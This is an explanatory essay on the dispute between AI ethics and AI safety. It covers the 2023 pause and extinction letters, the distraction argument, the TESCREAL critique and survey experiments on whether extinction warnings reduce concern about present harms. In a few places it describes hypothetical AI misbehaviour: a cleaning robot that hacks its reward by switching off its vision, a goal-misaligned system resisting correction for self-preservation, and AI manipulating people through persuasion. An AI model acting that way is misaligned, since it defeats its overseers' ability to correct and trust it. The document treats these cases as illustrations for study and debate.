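# Does AI Safety Distract from Present Harms, and Did AI Labs Sideline Safety and Ethics Work?

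## What AI ethics and AI safety are, and what is in dispute

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and practice that deal with harm from artificial intelligence. AI ethics covers the harms AI does to people and groups now, such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of privacy. AI safety is the effort to keep highly capable AI systems from causing catastrophe through misuse, goals their makers did not intend, or loss of human control. Much of this work concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

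The AI ethics and AI safety communities share an aim but do not get on well. In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who had just taken leave to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted in a talk that until recently he had thought the two terms meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the remark overly pointed but truer than one might wish.

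Critics of AI safety, many of them from AI ethics, complain that talk of extinction draws attention, money and legislation away from the harms AI already does. Separately, critics and former staff of AI companies complain that those companies cut or overruled both their ethics and safety teams as competition over products grew.

### Where the two fields came from

AI ethics developed around systems already in use. In December 2014, Hardt and Barocas's workshop *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* addressed growing anxiety about the role of machine learning in decisions about jobs, health care, education and policing. That workshop and several like it led to an annual conference now called ACM FAccT, which combines the initials of a professional society for computing with an abbreviation of the workshop's title. The conference first met in February 2018 at New York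 University's law school. Its organisers expected more than 450 people and put lawyers and social scientists on the programme alongside computer scientists.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a paper from that first meeting, became one of the field's best-known examples. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Two existing sets of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so they built a new set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The programs misclassified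 up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

An overall accuracy score can hide a gap like that. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one of the older datasets, so a program that got a third of them wrong would lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. The study tested how well programs guessed gender, not how well they matched faces to suspects, so the 34.7% error rate is not an estimate of wrongful arrests. It did show that products on the market were failing an identifiable group at a rate their makers could have measured themselves, and much later work in AI ethics has taken a similar approach.

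AI safety, by contrast, began with machines that nobody had built. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky had realised by 2003 that aligning such a machine with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined "existential risk" and included "badly programmed superintelligence" in a list of ways the world might end. In Bostrom's example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

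Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide public, with recommendations from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage explains that the worry about a superintelligent machine's goals rests on two theses. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. The second is that most final goals make certain intermediate aims useful, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. If both hold, a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to resist correction. Brundage, who later worked on policy at OpenAI, admired the book but also remarked that AI already affected billions of people, so governing it more democratically might matter whether or not superintelligence ever came.

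What turned this philosophy into something a machine learning researcher could work on was Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and illustrated five kinds with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean (negative side effects).
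- Rewarded for finding no mess, it may switch off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It has to tell rubbish from property without asking the owner every time (scalable oversight).
- It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence was unnecessary for this work and often made discussion needlessly speculative. They also said they strongly supported research on fairness and privacy, but had chosen to work on another class of problem.

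These origins gave the two fields no reason to feud. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin with a bank whose mortgage program turns down Black applicants although it never sees their race, perhaps because it uses their addresses, and only later discuss machines smarter than people. Yet by the 2020s the two communities seldom worked together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field.

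The labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety" do not clearly separate the two sets of concerns. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that concern for people in the distant future is a position in ethics, and that a biased policing system is a safety issue for the people it affects. They also doubt that there are only two camps. People disagree about whether recent AI is a step change, whether companies should release powerful models openly and whether AI firms hold too much power, and their answers do not divide them neatly into two groups.

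### The open letters of 2023

The disagreement was already years old when it reached the newspapers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over all the jobs, or one day outnumber and replace humanity. They also wanted new regulators, independent audits, watermarks to identify synthetic media, and liability for the harm AI causes, demands that many people in AI ethics could have supported. More than 1,000 researchers and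 technology leaders signed the letter at the start, and the total later passed 31,000.

The first work the letter cites is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They replied on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after a disputed departure from Google. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but objected that it focused on hypothetical dangers and addressed none of the harms already under way (DAIR 2023). (DAIR dates the letter to 28 March, the Future of Life Institute to 22 March.) Reuters covered the dispute in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which also reported that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute behind the letter.

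A second warning, one sentence long, followed on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced it: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in computer science. The heads of three frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had written about the cleaning robot. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement does not mention present-day harms, though the Center wrote in its press release that addressing them was also crucial.

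The chief executives' signatures matter to both complaints. Critics could ask why the people building the technology preferred to talk about extinction. People who took the executives at their word could later ask whether those executives had given their own safety teams the support that such a warning implied.

### Two separate claims

The *distraction hypothesis* is that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources given to present-day harms. It is mainly about society at large, in particular what newspapers cover, what lawmakers regulate and what funders pay for. The *deprioritisation claim* is that companies gave safety or ethics work less staff, computing power or authority than before, or than they had promised, because they were competing over products.

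Neither claim implies the other. If a company closes its fairness team and spends the money on researchers who worry about runaway AI, ethics work loses resources to safety work, though competition over products may have played no part. If the company instead moves both teams onto a chatbot to catch up with a competitor, both kinds of work lose resources to products, but not because of concern about extinction. If both teams grow while parliaments legislate on present and future dangers together, neither claim holds. Both claims can also be true at once, in different places.

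Häggström models distraction by treating attention to safety, *S*, and attention to ethics, *E*, as parts of a total, *T* = *S* + *E*. If the total is fixed, every gain for *S* is an equal loss for *E*. But alarm about extinction may also enlarge *T* by drawing in people who had not thought about the consequences of AI before. Ethics then loses only if *S* grows by more than *T* does. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because testing the distraction hypothesis means comparing the world with one in which nobody raised the alarm. The hypothesis could be right even if funding for AI ethics rose every year, because the funding might otherwise have risen faster. Funding could also fall for reasons unrelated to alarm about extinction.

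The deprioritisation claim depends on the baseline, although payroll records make it look easier to check. If a safety team grows from 20 people to 40 while its company grows from 200 to 2,000, the team has doubled in size but fallen from 10% of the staff to 2%. The claim also includes a cause, a race for market share. But companies also shrink teams in general layoffs, and they sometimes move specialists into product groups because they believe the specialists will have more influence there. A fall in headcount is equally consistent with all three explanations.

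### What the teams inside a company do

Whether "safety" lost ground at a company depends a good deal on who counts as safety staff. AI companies usually split the work among several kinds of team, whose names and responsibilities vary by company.

*Ethics teams*, which many companies call responsible AI teams, look for unfair or harmful effects of products on people. They check whether a program works worse for some groups than for others, whether a language model repeats stereotypes, and where the training data came from. Sometimes they also consider whether the company should launch a product. Their role is often advisory, so a company can keep such a team and ignore its advice.

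*Alignment teams* research how to get models to pursue the goals their developers intend. Many of their topics come from the 2016 list, such as how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check, or how to stop it gaming its reward. Some of this research is aimed at systems that do not exist yet. Some of it, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also improves the product, so it is hard to separate from product work.

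*Preparedness teams* (OpenAI's term) test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They follow the company's safety framework, its published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's early version of the framework had four main categories of danger, including persuasion. Häggström explains that persuasion was included because a system with no body could still act in the world by manipulating people.

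*Trust-and-safety teams* write the rules on what customers may do with a product, look for fraud, harassment and child abuse material, and close accounts. This kind of work comes from social media companies. Most of it deals with present-day harm, although few people would call it AI ethics, and the same staff may also have to deal with a user who asks how to make a nerve agent.

A company that closes an ethics team of ten and hires thirty people for trust and safety can be described as having abandoned AI ethics or as having more people than ever working on present-day harms, depending on whether trust and safety staff are counted. Similarly, the combined headcount for alignment research and trust and safety can rise while alignment research shrinks.

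The evidence on the distraction hypothesis consists of arguments, survey experiments in which people read warnings of catastrophe, counts of published papers, and the records of governments and funders. The evidence on the deprioritisation claim includes reports on particular companies from journalists, staff and the companies themselves; estimates of how many people and how much computing power safety work received; and records of what companies tested before releasing a model.

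## The argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms, and the replies

Critics mean different things when they say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Some mean that newspapers, lawmakers and funders have limited attention and money. Others object to who gets to define "safety", to what AI companies gain by calling their own products dangerous, or to the ideas that gave rise to the worry about extinction. Evidence against one of these complaints may not count against the others.

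### Limited attention and money

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told their readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, quote the editors' conclusion: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a summary of their paper "AI and the Falling Sky", that a breach of privacy or an artist's lost income looks trifling next to the end of humanity, so people stop worrying about it. They say funding shifts too, because frightened investors pay philosophers to study future threats. A University of Washington press release on the paper, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, also blames the reporters who invite such predictions.

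People were still making the argument in 2026. In September of that year Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that AI was already causing harm and that constant attention to the end of the world had made matters worse. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) suggests that extinction talk could add to present harms even if it distracted nobody, because people who hear that AI is immensely powerful may use it in war or medicine before it is ready, and trust its wrong answers. But the harm would then come from exaggerating AI's power, which advertisements can do as well as warnings.

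Talk of extinction could crowd out present harms in readers' minds, on newspaper front pages, in parliamentary timetables or in foundation budgets. Survey experiments have tested for this effect in individual readers and have not found it. Those results don't settle whether it happens in parliaments, which can run out of time for a subject even when voters still care about it.

The usual reply is that two concerns about the same technology need not compete. Price and Connelly call it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. Few people complain that news about hospital infections distracts from hospital waiting lists. A scandal over one is more likely to lead reporters to investigate the other.

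But this comparison assumes that both problems exist. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the large technology companies, who has dismissed existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, a better comparison would be a series of articles about ghosts on the wards. If reporters kept asking a doctor about the ghosts, the doctor could fairly call them a distraction from infections.

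Much of the argument therefore rests on the premise that the risk of extinction is very small. Critics often leave this premise unstated, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". For Häggström, the core issue is whether the risk is real. He sees a strong case for moving the money elsewhere if it is imaginary, but thinks silencing the people who work on it would be a serious mistake if it is real. He complains that critics in AI ethics rarely explain why the arguments for the risk fail.

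Price and Connelly use engineering to consider how small the risk would have to be before people could ignore it. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely disregard it. They recall that NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while engineers there put the actual chance at about one in 100 launches. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price and Connelly suggest that figure as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. Even at one in 10 million, a disaster that killed all eight billion people alive would amount to 800 expected deaths, and at one in 100 it would amount to 80 million.

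Price and Connelly argued that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger, without asking them to accept that it was real. Both have led a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so they are not neutral, but this seems a fair criticism of the word "fearmongering". It does not tell a funder what to do, because the value of another million dollars depends on how far it would reduce the risk as well as on how large the risk is. Somebody could take extinction seriously and still doubt that much of the available research would prevent it.

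#### A worked example with a budget

Suppose a group of foundations spends $10 million a year on the effects of AI, with $6 million for ethics and $4 million for safety. A warning about extinction persuades them to move $2 million from ethics to safety. The warning may also bring in new donors. Suppose a third of what they give goes to ethics.

| | Ethics | Safety | Total | Ethics' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
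| Before the warning | $6m | $4m | $10m | 60% |
| After it, with no new money | $4m | $6m | $10m | 40% |
| After it, with $3m of new money | $5m | $8m | $13m | 38% |
| After it, with $9m of new money | $7m | $12m | $19m | 37% |

With no new money, ethics loses $2 million. With $3 million of new money, the total grows, but ethics ends up $1 million worse off, because it gets $1 million from the new donors and loses $2 million to the transfer. With $9 million, ethics gains $1 million. In general, if new donors bring in *N*, a fraction *f* of it goes to ethics, and existing funders move *D* away from ethics, then ethics gains when *f* × *N* is greater than *D*. Here, *N* must exceed $6 million.

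Ethics' share falls in every case, even when ethics has more money than before. So a falling share of grants or published papers does not by itself show that ethics lost anything. But the $7 million in the last row would be a loss if ethics would have received $8 million without the warning.

Budgets can grow faster than legislative time or reporting staff. A legislature has a certain number of sitting days, and a newspaper's technology desk may have two reporters. Over a few months, it is probably better to treat both as fixed, though the newspaper can hire more reporters over a few years.

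#### Safeguards that serve both aims

Money for one concern can also pay for work on the other. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 *Time* article, Brauner and Chan argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Price and Connelly give an example of how present harm might make a later catastrophe harder to handle: if programs designed to keep people on their phones are damaging mental health, society will cope less well with every other threat.

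The two communities have sometimes asked for the same laws. Bristow and colleagues list open letters calling for the European Union's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, for restrictions on fake sexual images of real people, and for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. The last of these appeals to both communities because a researcher who can test a model without fear of a lawsuit or a closed account can check whether it shows racial bias and whether it gives help with weapons.

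Still, the overlap is only partial. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen does nothing for a person denied a mortgage by a biased program, and paying artists whose work went into the training data would not keep a machine under human control. Where the remedies differ, somebody has to choose which to fund, so the argument over budgets still applies.

### Who gets to define "safety"

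If "AI safety" means preventing extinction, then a wrongful arrest caused by a computer program is not a safety problem. Critics say the definition matters because it helps determine whose harm counts and who gets to advise on it. Bristow and colleagues note that people in AI ethics also use "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. Jecker and colleagues want attention to "AI justice" as well as AI safety.

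A complaint about privilege underlies this argument. Margaret Mitchell, who once oversaw ethical AI research at Google and co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, told Reuters in 2023, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Emily Bender, another co-author, made a similar argument that July in a post called "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", in which she rejected the idea that a single field had split in two. Bristow and colleagues quote her explanation that elites worry about extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

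In their reply to the pause letter, published through DAIR, Bender, Mitchell and their co-authors named people they wanted to hear from instead, including immigrants facing automated border controls, gig workers struggling to pay their bills, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering what AI systems produce. Timnit Gebru described one such job in a public conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. She said a Kenyan worker who had screened ChatGPT's output for five months told a reporter that he had lost his family because of the job's effect on his mental state. Meanwhile, she said, OpenAI was announcing a large team to save humanity from a future machine.

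Bender, Gebru and their co-authors also think talk of "powerful digital minds" puts responsibility in the wrong place. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, for example, discussing what the chatbot wanted does not help hold the company that sold it accountable.

One reply is that extinction would kill the people on DAIR's list too. In a part of his essay that he labels speculative, Häggström suggests that researchers who see most harm as done by the privileged to the marginalised may struggle to grasp a danger that strikes everybody. This is no better supported than Bender's theory about elites, and both explain why opponents might believe something without showing that the belief is wrong.

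A government could also define "safety" broadly enough to cover both biased policing and AI that escapes human control, and assign different teams to them. Bristow and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement. But a broad definition lets an institution drop one kind of work and still call the other "safety", and governments have since narrowed the remits of some official safety bodies.

The complaint about privilege may also explain why the complaint about attention is so bitter. Some defenders of AI safety suspect that the two communities are really competing for standing. Concern about both kinds of harm can grow at once, but an advisory panel has a fixed number of seats, and a minister can consult only so many experts. Critics in AI ethics have watched the safety community recruit students and place sympathetic people in influential jobs, as Bristow and colleagues report. Some of those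 critics suffered professionally for raising harms at companies that now spend money on safety, or at least claim to care about it. The reply that total concern is growing does little to address their complaint.

Gebru complained to Torres that Geoffrey Hinton, when CNN asked him about her concerns over language models, had called them minuscule compared with his own. Häggström quotes a longer statement in which Hinton ranks replacement by digital intelligence above bias and discrimination as a threat, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström says Gebru and Torres left out those last 14 words when they quoted the statement in a 2024 paper, and he calls the cut malicious. The full sentence still ranks bias and discrimination as the lesser threat, but it also shows that Hinton did not want society to ignore them.

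### What companies gain from warnings

Bristow and colleagues explain what a company could gain by announcing that its product might kill everyone. The warning makes the technology look powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It also gets executives into meetings with governments as the people who understand the danger. And if politicians concentrate on machines that do not exist yet, they may leave today's products alone and avoid awkward questions about copyright, surveillance and low pay.

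According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors of *Nature* also thought that talk of doomsday encouraged nations to race each other and allowed a narrow group of executives to dominate the debate. The philosopher David Thorstad says politicians benefit too, since they can talk about the future to draw attention away from their failure to deal with present problems. In autumn 2026, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* described the destruction of humanity as a story that the AI industry had imposed on the public.

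Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, tried to restate these complaints as an argument that could be checked. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms. The argument shows that it does distract from them only if both premises are true.

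They find no evidence that warnings caused the increase in investment. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. More investment need not mean less attention to present harms, since some of the money could go towards dealing with them. The signatories of the extinction statement also included many academics and others who do not share a company's interests, which counts against the claim that executives dominate the debate. These are good objections to the claim about investment but weaker ones to the claim about influence, because the heads of three frontier labs can matter more to a government than several hundred professors.

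The critics also disagree about what the companies want from regulators. Some say warnings about extinction postpone regulation, while others say they lead to too much of it, through expensive rules that only large companies can afford. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, held the second view. In November 2023, as DigiTimes reported, he accused Demis Hassabis and other rivals of playing up existential risk to achieve "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends its regulation to its own benefit. Hassabis rejected the charge. A company might conceivably want both outcomes, with strict licences for models that only its small competitors would struggle to get approved and no new rules on the products it already sells. But critics who make this accusation should specify which rules they mean, because a law that delays a large company's own release is evidence against the accusation.

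AI executives, including LeCun, use the distraction argument themselves. Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’*, reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, thought the public should be discussing "real risks" instead of extinction. One of his two main examples was that fake accounts run by AI could flood social media and make an opinion look like a consensus, so he wanted platforms to verify that their users were human. The other was chatbots giving medical advice, which he said they should not do without a doctor's supervision. These are sensible worries, but verifying users would have fallen mainly on social media companies, and neither remedy would have greatly burdened a firm that sells software to businesses. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that AI's current problems deserved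 full attention.

If we discount warnings of extinction because executives benefit from them, we should also discount dismissals of the risk by executives who benefit from dismissing it. We would then know little more about whether the risk is real. Price and Connelly advise institutions to filter out attacks on a messenger's motives unless those attacks bear on whether the warning is credible.

An article in *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised in Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, grants that companies have a reason to present AI as world-changing but doubts that warning of catastrophe is an obvious way to market it. That doubt is reasonable for most products, but danger is harder to separate from power when the product is intelligence. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the executives who signed the statement believed that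 existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once and handed everything over to governments. An executive could answer that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone more reckless. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether that answer is sincere or an excuse, except by watching what the company does when safety requires it to give something up.

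Suspicion of AI companies also does not have to lead to the distraction argument. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* (Current Affairs, 2026) treats extinction as one of many possible catastrophes. It uses the executives' own warnings as part of the case against them and asks why governments let private companies take such risks at all.

### The TESCREAL critique

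Gebru and Torres object to the intellectual ancestry of AI safety, and of the AI industry along with it. In "The TESCREAL bundle", published in 2024, they gave a single name to seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism is the project of using technology to enhance human beings radically.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, from around 1990.
- Singularitarianism centres on the expectation that machines will soon improve themselves far beyond human intelligence.
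- Cosmism adds the settlement of space and the re-engineering of the universe.
- Rationalism is a community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve people's reasoning.
- Effective altruism tries to do the most good possible with the resources available.
- Longtermism gives great weight to the effects of present actions on the far future.

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most things a person can, has roots in eugenics. In its account, twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, developed the idea of transhumanism. The later movements took over its vision of a superior, posthuman future, and they share members, conferences and donors. People from these movements then helped to found and fund the companies trying to build AGI. The paper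 argues that discriminatory attitudes from the eugenics movement remain widespread in this effort, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while their builders use the language of "safety" to escape accountability.

On this view, people who fear AGI and people who long for it are much the same. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru called utopia and apocalypse two sides of the same coin, because in both, building or guarding a godlike machine is the most important job in the world. As an example, she said that Elon Musk signed the pause letter and then promptly announced his own AI company.

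Torres, a former longtermist, explained how these beliefs could make present harms look small. By one estimate, the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people. If all lives count equally, raising the chance of that future by one part in 10⁴⁸ would be worth 10 billion expected lives. That is more than the number of people now alive, and far more than the roughly 1.3 billion living in what the United Nations calls multidimensional poverty. Torres quoted Nick Bostrom's description of the worst disasters of the last century as "mere ripples" on the great sea of life. Gebru added that such a philosophy suits billionaires, because it is about saving humanity and has little to do with how they treat their workers.

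Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, accepts that the label has some use. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, yet both assume that machines can match human minds and that the future will be very strange. Similarly, a medieval peasant would be struck more by American Republicans' and Democrats' shared belief in elections than by their differences, but nobody would conclude that the two parties have the same politics. Brennan objects that Torres treats shared assumptions as a shared ideology, when many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

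Häggström is harsher and calls much of the 2024 paper "grievance archaeology". He grants that some facts fit Torres's picture, such as lab heads signing the extinction statement and then continuing to race to build AI. His larger point is that a claim's origins do not refute it. Even if some of the first people to warn about runaway AI held repellent views about race or disability, that does not affect whether such an AI would be dangerous or resist being switched off.

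I find this convincing as a reply about truth, but it does not dispose of the part about longtermism -- 

which is something people believe now and act on, and so more than an ancestor. If a funder ranks causes by counting trillions of possible people, present harms really will come near the bottom. Brennan answers that philosophers in these movements treat such results as paradoxes to escape from, and that large funders in effective altruism spread their money across causes, including help for people alive today. In Brennan's view the real disagreement is about facts: people who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years worry about AI, and people who do not think so worry about something else.

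Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but has stopped relying on it in public. If AI could kill people alive today within years, that is alarming even without considering future generations. The case for AI safety then doesn't need the longtermist premise, but it depends more heavily on the danger being both near and reasonably likely.

Bristow and colleagues suggest a way to keep what is useful in the critique. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and the particular conceptions of it that people defend. Someone can accept the concept of AI safety but reject a conception in which safety matters because it makes a posthuman future possible. Critics then have to say which research or policy the objectionable ideas have distorted, and defenders have to answer for that work.

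### The opposite complaint

If total attention is fixed, concern about present harms can draw it away from catastrophic risk just as easily. Bristow and colleagues report that some people in AI safety compare working only on present harms to rearranging the deckchairs on the *Titanic*. Some also fear that politicians who regard work on bias as partisan will dismiss anything called AI safety along with it.

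Häggström expected the two sides to accuse each other equally, but he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The safety researchers he spoke to almost never objected to ethics work itself, only to being told to stop talking. He writes mainly from the safety side, and his impression comes from reading and conversation, not from a count. The imbalance may also have an innocent explanation, since people who believe they are winning an argument over attention have less reason to complain about it.

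Häggström would prefer both communities to see AI accelerationism, the view that caution and regulation are the main threat to the benefits of AI, as a common opponent. But the alliances have shifted. Melanie Mitchell and LeCun argued together in a public debate in June 2023 that AI posed no existential risk, against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. LeCun's enthusiasm for rapid progress made him an awkward partner for Mitchell, a critic of the industry.

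### What each argument predicts

The arguments differ in what they would lead us to expect from the record:

- If attention and money are limited, then news coverage, funding and legislation on present harms should have fallen after the warnings of spring 2023, or grown more slowly than they otherwise would have. The effect should be strongest where the total cannot grow quickly, as with parliamentary time. If the concerns are complements, both should have risen together.
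- If control of the word "safety" matters, then official bodies and company teams with that name should have dropped discrimination and labour from their work, and their advisory panels should have few members from AI ethics.
- If warnings serve companies, then the companies that warn most should support rules on future models while opposing rules on what they sell now. Investment should rise after warnings and not only after new products. Companies should also go quiet, or break their promises, once safety begins to delay a release.
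- If intellectual ancestry shapes priorities, then longtermists should give less to present harms than other people who think catastrophe equally likely. If Brennan is right that the dispute is about facts, estimates of the risk should predict people's priorities and their philosophy should add little.
- If present harms crowd out catastrophic risk, then funding and staff for work on catastrophe should fall, or grow more slowly, when concern about bias or misinformation surges.

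## Survey experiments on whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms

If talk of extinction makes biased software or lost jobs look trivial, people who have just read about extinction should be less concerned about those harms. Researchers can test this by showing warnings to some people and not to others, then asking everyone about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 10,800 participants in total. It is the main experimental evidence on the distraction hypothesis.

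### What the participants read and rated

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, though people who sign up for paid surveys are not a cross-section of either country.

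Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three of the groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about AI as a threat to human existence, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another only about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The headlines and texts came from real news items, which Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. The rewriting may have removed some of the drama that critics complain about, and readers unmoved by a sober paragraph about runaway AI might react differently to a tabloid front page.

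Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February the main question was about *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In May they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether it would happen within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did), and in June they used all three measures.

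### What the extinction headlines changed

The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. A change of +0.28 on a five-point scale would result if 28 in every 100 people raised their answer by one point and the rest kept theirs the same.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
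| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

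A *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data, and they adjusted the *p* values upwards to allow for the number of tests. Without that adjustment, three or four results would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance even if all 69 hypotheses were false.

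The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not generally lower people's ratings of its immediate harms, and in February they raised them. In June, participants in every group rated immediate risks above existential ones on both capability and likelihood, including those who had just read about the end of humanity.

Respondents rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, which is odd if one of them is extinction. This may be partly because the scale stops at 10, so someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

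In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did, a difference that narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. This fits Jecker and colleagues' argument that harms such as breaches of privacy look small next to extinction. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the result. It had no British participants, so the effect could be specific to Britain, but a chance result in May seems more likely.

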